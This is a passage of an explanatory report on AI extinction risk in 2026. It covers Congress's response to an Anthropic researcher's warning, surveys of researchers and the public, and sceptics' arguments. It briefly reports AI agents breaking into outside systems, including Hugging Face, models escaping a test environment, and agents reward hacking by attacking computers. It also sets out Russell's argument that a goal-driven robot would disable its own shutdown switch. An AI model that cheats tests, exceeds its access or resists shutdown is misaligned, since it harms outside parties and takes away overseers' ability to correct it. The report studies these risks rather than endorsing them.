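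CNA's *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* described a broader reaction than earlier warnings by company staff had received, with comments from lawmakers who rarely took part in debates about AI. Cruz said he was working on a bill with John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Thune had said in July that he had been working on the bill "for quite a while", so it was not a response to Coxon.

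Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, counted dozens of members calling for urgent action, mostly Democrats, but found little urgency among congressional leaders. The House of Representatives had only four more days in session before the November elections, and its Republican speaker planned to use some of that time on a narrow bill about data centres. Many Democrats talked about AI as something to address in 2027. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

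The proposals also differed in how much they depended on the worry about superintelligence. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced later that month, makes little sense without it. According to Common Dreams, the bill would forbid the development of superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI until federal safety rules exist, and create a cabinet-level agency for AI. Representative Ted Lieu's proposal depended on the worry least. He wanted every AI system to have a "kill switch" that a person could use. This would be useful against a misbehaving agent of the kind that caused trouble that summer, but might be useless against a superintelligence because of the off-switch problem.

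Two days after Coxon's posts, Trump was asked about extinction and said he had no such concern. He feared a "very bad position" if the United States failed to "win AI", and said it led China "by a pretty good period" (The Indian Express, *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn of extinction*). Some Republicans agreed with him about the tone of the warnings. When Amodei published his essay on slowing down, Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio accused him of an "alarmist approach" and called his comments "panic-inducing" (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*).

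### A voluntary accord and talks with China

On 29 September Trump signed an accord at the White House with Altman, Amodei, Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) described it as voluntary and mostly concerned with having internal and external auditors assess safety. The accord did not rule out later regulation, but Trump has encouraged "self-policing". TVW, a public-affairs broadcaster in Washington State, reported that developers also let intelligence agencies examine new models before release through a voluntary partnership, and that no law requires them to.

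Outside auditing was close to the first step in Amodei's plan, so the president had endorsed something the companies had been asking for. But the only penalty for a company that broke the accord would be embarrassment.

A few days earlier, after a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel with China for communicating about AI incidents, and a regular dialogue. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the next exchange was due by November. Officials from the two countries had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and in November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The incident channel is a modest step that doesn't limit what either country builds, but it would be useful if one country's AI agents attacked computers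 in the other and each government had to work out whether the attack was deliberate.

The White House had not accepted the concern about superintelligent AI, although the American titles of the accord and the dialogue both include "Super Intelligence". MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* explains that the Trump administration uses "SI" simply as its word for AI. China called the talks an AI dialogue in its statement. When Trump wrote after the elections that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", he was mainly praising the AI industry and its data centres, not endorsing superintelligence in the usual sense.

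### The midterm elections

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, and they will take control in January 2027. Several Democratic candidates had campaigned against technology companies. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, mention Gina Hinojosa, who was elected governor of Texas, and Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio. Both drew on voters' unease about data centres.

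The result should not be read as a vote on superintelligence. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside certain local races and ballot measures, even though he writes a newsletter on AI policy and had good reason to play up its importance. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue. Most voters, including most Republicans, opposed having one built in their community.

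Local ballot measures produced the most lopsided results. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, counted 41 measures on data centres, 40 of which went against the data centres. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that they ranged from bans to rules about zoning and approval. Cato generally opposes regulation, but these are fair cautions. Voters can also reject a data centre because of electricity bills without having any opinion about whether machines will escape human control.

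The new majority nevertheless gave people worried about superintelligence much better prospects of seeing Congress act. On the day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari urged Democrats to put a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence at the top of their agenda. Hinton warned that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act. More cautious Democrats proposed measures that people could support without believing that AI might cause human extinction. According to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reporting. Democratic committee leaders in the House had already asked five leading companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them.

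Hashim expected a strong law in the first months of 2027, with compulsory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. The National Law Review wrote that many proposals might not become law before the 2028 elections. Votes were still being counted when Hashim wrote, but Democrats looked likely to have 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate and at most 261 of the 435 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats could pass one with the support of four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so they would need 11 Republican senators and at least 29 Republican representatives. Hashim's forecast therefore depends on Trump agreeing to sign, which Hashim thought more likely after such a heavy defeat but far from certain.

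By early December, the Associated Press found no clear consensus in Congress on what a final law should contain or whether federal rules should override state rules. Sanders was calling AI development a national emergency. A new group, Irreplaceable, had started a campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the 1980s movement to freeze nuclear weapons.

### Why September 2026?

People had been giving similar warnings for years, so the effect of Coxon's post needs explaining. The closest comparison is with Jan Leike, who resigned in May 2024 as a leader of OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligent systems and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Lichtenberg gives 6.1 million views for Leike's post and over 100 million for Coxon's. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal blog, put Coxon's count at 169 million by 13 September, about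 28 times Leike's.

People may have taken the warning more seriously because there was now better evidence for it. When Leike wrote, there was no widely known case of a company's agents breaking into outside systems. Two companies disclosed such cases a few weeks before Coxon wrote. Coxon called the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face a "warning shot" that had made agreements to slow down more feasible. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2016 paper on concrete safety problems, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". But the evidence had been public since July. On 9 September, the day after Coxon's posts, Republican Senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI to ask about the Hugging Face attack. A few other lawmakers had written in the preceding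 weeks, so the incidents had some effect by themselves, but a much smaller one.

The reach of a warning depends less on the standing of the person giving it than one might expect. Coxon's warning did not have the smallest audience of the three, although Leike was far more senior and Hinton, a Nobel laureate, was better known than either. Coxon had the advantage that colleagues still working at Anthropic backed him within a day or so. Their support may have helped his posts spread, but it may also have resulted from the attention the posts were already getting.

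Organised advocacy better explains the response in Congress than the number of views the posts received. Lawmakers could react within hours because they already had bills to promote, and groups that had spent years briefing them were partly responsible for that. Nothing in the reporting suggests that a campaign was behind the posts. Coxon had prepared to some extent, since he spoke to the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, but one person can do that without an organisation.

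The remaining explanation is the "availability cascade", which the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described in 1999. People tend to judge how likely a danger is by how easily they can think of examples. When a claim is repeated often, it comes to mind more easily and seems more plausible, so more people repeat it. People who know little about a subject also reasonably take others' apparent belief as evidence, without noticing that those others were copying too, and people who have doubts may keep quiet to avoid looking foolish or callous. Kuran and Sunstein also wrote about activists who set off cascades on purpose, so this explanation does not exclude advocacy.

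A cascade would explain why two fairly similar posts had such different audiences, since a small early advantage, perhaps a few shares by popular accounts, can grow into an enormous one. There are also hints of social pressure, since the senior Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong would only say so anonymously. But Coxon described the opposite pressure inside the companies, where people were afraid in private and reassuring in public. If he was right, his posts may have made it easier for worried employees to speak up, while discouraging people who disagreed with him. As Lichtenberg notes, a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so identifying one would not settle whether to believe Coxon.

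The backlash against data centres is an alternative to all four explanations. Lichtenberg reports that three organisations tracking public opinion found that it turned against data centres in February and March 2026, after being evenly split. By September, 77% of respondents in one survey were worried about rising electricity prices. People who were already angry with AI companies over electricity bills may have been quick to share a post accusing those companies of gambling with their lives. The CBS News exit polls are consistent with this, since voters who thought AI did more harm than good were also the ones who opposed data centres, but the polls don't show which opinion came first.

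The comparison between Leike and Coxon can't separate these causes, because nearly all of them grew stronger between May 2024 and September 2026. By September 2026, the models were more capable, more authorities had spoken out, advocates were better organised, data centres were unpopular and an election was eight weeks away. The social platform X may also have changed how it chooses which posts to show people. The messages also differed more than Lichtenberg suggests. Leike mainly criticised his employer's priorities, whereas Coxon wrote about everyone dying, which people are far more likely to share. View counts also don't measure how many people believed the posts, and many of those who saw them may have laughed at them.

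The letter that over 1,100 AI company employees signed in July 2026 is a more useful comparison. By then OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and data centres were unpopular. The signatories included Anthropic's co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, and the letter was organised, which Coxon's posts apparently were not. Yet according to Lichtenberg it produced nothing like the same political response, so evidence, authority, advocacy and public anger were not enough in July. The signatories asked for tools to control the pace of research, while Coxon said that people might die, so the difference may be due to his blunter message, to a cascade, or to both. The cascade better explains why so many politicians spoke in the same week than what they proposed, because several of their bills were older than his posts.

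## What do surveys and counts show about belief and effort?

AI researchers who answered surveys between 2016 and 2024 typically put the probability of human extinction or a comparable disaster from AI at 5% or 10%. They were already giving such answers before ChatGPT and the public statements of 2023. Most of the public also say the danger is real when pollsters ask, but do not treat it as a priority. Few people work on the problem full time.

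### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups: people who had attended conferences on the theory of AI, people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek AI society, and the 100 most-cited authors in AI. Of the 549 people contacted, 170 replied. Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, reported that the median respondent saw a 50% chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs by about 2040 to 2050. On average, respondents saw about a one-in-three chance that this would turn out badly for humanity, including an 18% chance of an existential catastrophe.

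People from the conferences on general intelligence, who had chosen to spend their time on the subject, gave the catastrophe an average probability of 24%, while the most-cited authors gave it 8%. The second figure is a better guide to mainstream opinion, but only 29 of the 100 authors replied.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues began a larger series of surveys in 2016. They invited researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 21% response rate. Respondents were asked to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects. The median probability for the worst, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5%.

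The team repeated the survey between June and August 2022. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), almost all the questions were identical, but the team added some directly about extinction. In 2023 the team expanded the survey from two publication venues to six and wrote to around 20,000 people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results.

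AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Czech technology site SMARTmania, in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, gives a median of 10% and an average of 18% for extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment.

| Survey | Who received it | Replies | Answer for extinction or a comparable outcome |
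|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2013 | Four groups, including the 100 most-cited authors | 170 (31%) | Average of 18% |
| 2016 | Authors from two conferences | 352 (21%) | Median of 5% |
| 2022 | Authors from the same two conferences | 738 (17%) | Medians of 5%, 5% and 10% on three questions |
| 2023 | Authors from six venues | 2,778 (15%) | Medians of 5%, 5%, 5% and 10% on four questions |
| December 2024 | Authors from top venues | 1,580 (about 10%) | Median of 10% on the question SMARTmania reports |

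The apparent doubling in the last row may not be real. The median answer to one of the questions was already 10% in 2022 and 2023, and SMARTmania does not specify which wording its figure refers to. It reports 1,489 answers, from nearly everyone who took part, whereas in 2023 AI Impacts split respondents among three wordings. The new figure may therefore combine several wordings or come from a single one that everybody saw.

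The median can also jump here because people tend to answer in round numbers. Suppose 51 of 100 researchers answer 5% and 49 answer 10%. The median is 5%. If two people move up to 10%, the median doubles, while the average rises by only a tenth of a percentage point. The actual averages differed little, at 16.2% for the most general wording in 2023 and 18% in the later survey. Concern may have grown slightly, but these figures can't show that it doubled.

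The surveys are much better evidence that the concern is older than the statements. The 2022 survey closed about three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and nine months before the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction risk. The Center's organisers believed many experts privately took the risk seriously, and the survey's confidential answers suggest they were right.

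Researchers changed their minds far more about timing. In 2023 they gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than respondents had estimated in 2022. Hinton and Bengio also revised their own timelines in 2023.

### How wording changes the answer

In a 2023 survey, AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three questions about extinction. The first was about the chance that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second added "within the next 100 years". The third was about the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. The median answer was 5% for each of the first two questions and 10% for the third.

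Those answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way it could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more probable than extinction from AI by any route. The groups were random, so differences between the people in them are unlikely to explain the result. Perhaps the third question made a disaster easier to imagine by naming a cause. A change of wording can produce a difference as large as the one between 5% and 10%.

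Forecasts of dates are even more sensitive to how the question is asked. The respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not expect all occupations to become fully automatable until 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, even though a machine that does every task better than people should be able to do every job.

The largest recorded effect of question framing comes from a Forecasting Research Institute study described in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The institute first gave people examples of unlikely events, such as a one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked the ordinary question. A full millionfold drop would turn 5% into one in 20 million.

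AI Impacts doubts that this discredits its own figures. It argues that someone who means one in a million, but feels obliged to enter a whole number, would presumably write 0 or 1, not 5. Also, if 5% were a careless answer, one would expect researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of such machines to give lower figures, but theirs were similar to the rest or somewhat higher. These are reasonable replies, and AI Impacts knows of only one observation of the effect. Still, the result suggests that some people have no settled number in mind until a question prompts one.

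Survey results depend as much on the outcome being asked about as on the form of the answer. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025 and judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe within five years under business as usual. The study's examples of a catastrophe were a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, so a very expensive computer failure could qualify without killing anyone. This makes its results hard to compare with those of the AI Impacts surveys, which sound far less alarming.

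### Does the median researcher expect a 10% chance of extinction?

Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW that the median respondent to AI Impacts' survey saw roughly a 10% chance "that this technology kills us all if we keep building it". That number is defensible because it matches SMARTmania's figure for the latest survey and one of the four medians from 2023, although the other three were 5%. AI Impacts itself is more cautious, saying that the median researcher puts the risk at 5% or more.

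The phrase "kills us all" is harder to defend because the questions also cover permanent disempowerment, so a researcher who expects people to survive under the control of machines would include that outcome in their estimate. AI Impacts admits that respondents may have given literal extinction only a small part of the probability, since some wrote about other disasters in their comments. The questions also omit the condition "if we keep building it".

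A median can also give a false impression of agreement. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* complained that many headlines in January 2024 reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. But *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) notes that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers to the general question ranged from 0% to 70%. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least 10%. A fairer headline would be that researchers disagree widely and a large minority consider the risk substantial.

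Many people who see a substantial risk are still optimistic overall. In the same survey, 68% thought good outcomes from such machines were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

### Who answers, and who doesn't

These surveys include only researchers who chose to reply. Suppose AI Impacts invites 1,000 researchers, 150 reply, and 75 of those put the risk at 5% or more. Based on the replies alone, the share of all 1,000 who hold that view could be anywhere from 7.5%, if none of the 850 who didn't reply share it, to 92.5%, if they all do.

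A bigger sample does not make up for a low response rate. AI Impacts mentions another recent survey that was 53% larger than its own 2023 survey but had a response rate of 4%. If half of those respondents held a view, the share of everyone invited who held it could be anywhere from 2% to 98%.

AI Impacts therefore looked for signs that worried researchers had been more likely to reply. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and the survey offered payment, so people had reasons to take part besides worry about extinction. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few quit when extinction came up. Only 10.3% said the social effects of such machines had been a particular interest of theirs, which puts a rough upper limit on the share of respondents who came from the AI safety community.

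The most telling check compared people by how much they had thought about the subject. Those who had thought about it a little or very little, and had discussed it a few times at most, also gave a median of 5%. If committed worriers had pushed up the overall median, this group's median should have been lower.

Several checks compared the researchers who replied with those who did not. In 2016 the team looked up 399 researchers who had not replied and found that they differed only slightly from respondents in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that respondents to a separate 2019 survey had less-cited work and were more likely to work at universities than those who did not reply. In 2023 women replied about two-thirds as often as researchers in general, and tended to expect less extreme outcomes. Researchers with first degrees from Asia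 also replied less often, but gave higher estimates of risk than others. These two biases affect the results in opposite directions.

Such comparisons can't detect a difference of opinion between two researchers with the same career. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined to take part a link where they could explain why. Only 12 did, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from present ones.

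Still, the majority who didn't reply would have to differ greatly from those who did to overturn the result. If only a quarter of the 1,000 researchers in the example put the risk at 5% or more, about 21% of those who didn't reply would hold that view, compared with 50% of those who did. This is possible, but none of the checks found a gap close to that size.

A survey of a Harvard audience lacked these precautions. People at a public event on existential risk from AI answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question before the discussion began. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer in the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers' figure. The wording was slightly different and the survey took place more than two years later, but the main reason for the gap is probably that people who worry about AI risk are more likely to attend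 an event about it.

The same caution applies to the interviews with current and former AI company staff that Palisade Research, a non-profit, published in autumn 2026. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledged that they were unrepresentative.

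Small studies can reveal differences that a single median hides. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 people from leading companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. Twenty considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers about explosive growth. Company staff may know more about the newest systems, but they also have more reason to believe their work will transform the world.

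For a survey published in 2025, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts about the ideas behind concern over advanced AI. About 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, Bostrom's name for the drives Omohundro described. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. Understanding the arguments may make people worried, or people who find the subject silly may not read about it. Field's survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

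In the newest survey of researchers, the publication Cybernews questioned only 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI, between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that nearly 40% wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced systems. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible, but almost half expected AI's long-term effects to be good.

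### Professional forecasters are less worried

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together experts and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting political and economic events. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The institute counted a fall in the human population below 5,000 as extinction but did not count disempowerment, so its figures are not directly comparable with AI Impacts' results.

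The two groups spent months exchanging arguments, with prizes for persuasive ones, but their views barely converged. The superforecasters had a better general forecasting record, but they earned it on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting human extinction.

Both groups also underestimated AI progress. The institute later found that the superforecasters had given an AI system a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts had given it 8.6%. Two companies' systems did so in July 2025. Across all the questions settled by then, neither group was clearly more accurate.

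The institute's newer panel gives little support to the idea that superforecasters worry less simply because they expect powerful AI to arrive later. In the survey for Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which ran in April and May, both groups estimated when artificial general intelligence would arrive if it came before 2100. The median was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, though the panel's members differ from those of 2022.

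Some forecasts now come from AI systems. In September 2026, the economist Tim Harford described the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing around a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. They also estimate the chance of much smaller disasters, such as ones that kill a thousand people. People can check some of those predictions within a few years, an advantage over most estimates of extinction.

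Kauk asked 241 language models AI Impacts' general question, and their median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, since 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. A person who asks a chatbot for the probability of extinction may therefore get the researchers' answer without learning how much the researchers disagree.

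### What the public believes

Many Americans thought the danger was real well before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. In October 2025, YouGov surveyed 1,770 adults for Yahoo News. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% said AI was "somewhat" or "very likely" to destroy humanity, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for people to control.

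Public First asked 12,407 adults in six Western countries a similar question for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026, days after Coxon's posts. According to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), between 55% and 65% in each country called the destruction of humanity almost certain, a significant risk or a moderate risk, rather than a very small risk or no risk. Across the six countries, 12% called it almost certain.

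In the United States, 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом* reports that 17% of Public First's respondents chose "almost certain", 20% a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, a total of 63%. The ten-point difference from YouGov's 53% does not show that fear rose, because people can call a risk moderate without thinking it likely. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 5%, like the median AI researcher, might reasonably have told Public First that the risk was moderate and YouGov that it was not likely at all.

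Support for slowing down also varies with the question. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* describes the Politico poll as offering a choice between a pause to reduce risks and further development for "significant benefits". Between 45% and 51% in each country chose the pause. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports stronger support among over 1,300 likely American voters. The polling firm Data for Progress asked them about Sanders and Casar's bill, whose pause would last only until there were safety rules. A temporary pause is easier to support, and a description of a bill seldom mentions what people would give up. The firm released its results the day after Coxon's posts, so the posts are unlikely to explain them.

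The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. In that poll, 55% thought slowing AI development would be good, and 13% thought it would be bad. In an AP-NORC poll a week later, 64% said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*).

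In all these polls the pollster raised the subject. People can sincerely say that a danger is serious and still rarely think about it. The AP-NORC poll asked about each concern separately, so respondents could call several of them very important without having to choose between them. Interfax's *Большинство американцев выступают за замедление развития ИИ* reports that 81% of the 2,140 respondents thought it very important to keep AI under human control, and 77% thought the same about protecting workers.

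One question in the Reuters/Ipsos poll made respondents choose which mattered more, and 73% chose developing AI safely and responsibly, while 23% chose staying ahead of other countries. This is good evidence that most Americans reject the argument that safety must wait until the US has beaten China, but it does not show where AI ranks against the cost of living or health care.

An open question is a better test of priority. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. In the years up to 2025, answers about computers or technology usually made up about 1% or less of the total, though the share may well have risen since September 2026. Yet in 2025, 53% of respondents told YouGov that AI would probably destroy humanity. Many people had evidently come to believe in the danger without it becoming one of their main concerns.

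### How many papers, and how many people?

How much work counts as AI safety depends heavily on the definition. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, November 2026) observed that a small circle of non-profits mainly concerned with existential risk had almost monopolised the term. Many researchers who publish on safety use it much more broadly.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed research on AI safety, which it defined broadly enough to include any general method for making AI systems safer or more reliable. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched databases for AI papers up to November 2023 with words such as "safe", "robust" or "align", followed references from influential papers, and kept 383. The number of papers per year had grown since 2016. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, for example image-recognition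 systems that make mistakes when some of their training pictures have the wrong labels. The smallest group dealt with undesirable behaviour, including whether a system would accept correction and what might happen if it could change its own code.

The problems closest to concerns about superintelligence made up the smallest part of the safety research in the sample. The search may understate their share because it left out web forums and most unreviewed papers, where much of the discussion of superintelligence takes place.

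Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated in 2024 that safety, broadly defined, accounted for about 2% of AI research. The share for work on superintelligence must be smaller, since that 2% includes a lot of ordinary reliability research.

Counts of people usually define AI safety more narrowly. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that about 400 people, and possibly anywhere from 200 to 1,000, were working directly on reducing existential risk from AI in 2022. In 2025 Stephen McAleese counted about 1,100 full-time workers at organisations devoted to AI safety, with roughly 600 in technical research and the rest in subjects such as policy. The two estimates used different methods, so the growth between them is approximate. Both would exclude a professor who works on reliable image recognition, although her papers would count as safety research under the broader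 definition.

For comparison, AI Impacts found around 20,000 researchers to invite to its 2023 survey from just six publication venues. Outside checks on the leading companies involve far fewer people. Mother Jones reports that METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks to study how much AI was speeding up the company's work. Anthropic has since said it will give six METR staff access similar to an employee's.

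## Why do some researchers and scholars still reject the worry?

The best-known sceptics each doubt at least one of the steps between a very capable machine and the end of humanity. They don't all doubt the same step, so new evidence can weaken one sceptic's case without affecting another's. Few of them think AI is harmless. By late 2026 several took the danger of AI-assisted attacks seriously, and some expected superintelligence to arrive eventually.

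### Too far off to work on

In March 2015, Andrew Ng, a member of the 2009 panel who was then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. People might one day settle Mars and make it crowded and polluted, but nobody could do anything useful about that yet. Ng was claiming that superintelligence was very distant and that early work on it would be wasted.

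The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, had written a few months earlier that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He later argued that people overestimated AI because they tended to credit a program with everything a person doing the same task would know. A person who can tell that a photograph shows people playing frisbee also knows roughly how far a frisbee flies and whether it can be eaten. In 2017 a program could label the photograph correctly without knowing any of this.

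In 2016 Oren Etzioni, another member of the 2009 panel, polled the fellows of the AAAI, senior researchers honoured by the society. He quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought it would arrive. Of the 193 fellows, 80 replied. None chose the next 10 years, 6 chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years and 20 chose never. MIT Technology Review headlined his article with the claim that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

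Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that Etzioni's results did not support the headline. Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not how dangerous it would be, and someone who expected it in 30 years could be very worried. Russell also answered Ng, whose comparison works only if nobody is trying to reach Mars. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell compared AI research to a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

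The first deadline in Etzioni's poll passed in September 2026 with no system meeting Bostrom's definition, as the fellows had predicted. But the claim that superintelligence is centuries away looks much weaker. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the testing organisation METR, estimates the longest tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. The figure has risen from a few minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to at least 16 hours for a model tested in 2026. These are mostly software tasks, and METR considers its estimates above 16 hours unreliable. Still, any current chatbot can answer Brooks's questions about frisbees. Some of Brooks's predictions remain open, including one from 2018 that no robot would seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048.

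Ng's second claim has had a mixed record. Researchers described reward hacking in 2016, ten years before OpenAI's agents cheated on a test by attacking other people's computers. The early work therefore identified a real problem but didn't prevent it.

Etzioni still thinks superintelligent AI is a distant prospect. "We are very far away," he told The New York Times in September 2026, as Broad and Metz report in *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process*. He said that if he had to choose between worrying about an escaped AI system that killed millions and an escaped virus that did, he would choose the virus, "no contest". That is a reasonable ranking of present dangers, but people can prepare for both.

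Not all sceptics think that powerful AI is far off. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, has argued that something like artificial general intelligence may already exist. He nevertheless told Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, that extinction by AI was "a made-up risk" that people had picked up from films. He compared it to the chance of aliens landing tomorrow and wiping everyone out. Unlike an alien landing, however, powerful AI is something people are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to bring about.

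### Intelligence and the urge to dominate

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in Scientific American, Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador offered an objection that doesn't depend on when superintelligent AI might arrive. They argued that intelligence became linked with the urge to dominate in humans because we evolved as social primates, among whom clever individuals could gain status and leave more offspring. Machines have no such history, and intelligence alone does not create that urge, they wrote, "any more than horns do". They were more concerned about AI weapons and lost jobs.

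The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker has made a similar case for years. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* (2022), he mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". In September 2026 he wrote an open letter to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had challenged him to a public debate. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, he said that stories such as the paperclip maximiser confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate.

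In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker argued that being smart is different from wanting something, which is much the same as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. But Pinker sees no reason to expect a very intelligent machine to have a harmful goal, while Bostrom concludes that it could have one.

Russell replies that even a harmless goal can give a machine a reason to prevent its own shutdown. In a public exchange with LeCun and Zador in 2019, he described a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Suppose it scores one point if the coffee arrives and nothing otherwise, and there is a 2% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. It can expect 0.98 points if it leaves the switch alone and 1 point if it disables the switch first. The robot has no ambition or fear of death, but disabling the switch scores higher, and would still score higher if the chance of a shutdown were one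 in a million. This is a simple case of the drives that Omohundro described in 2008.

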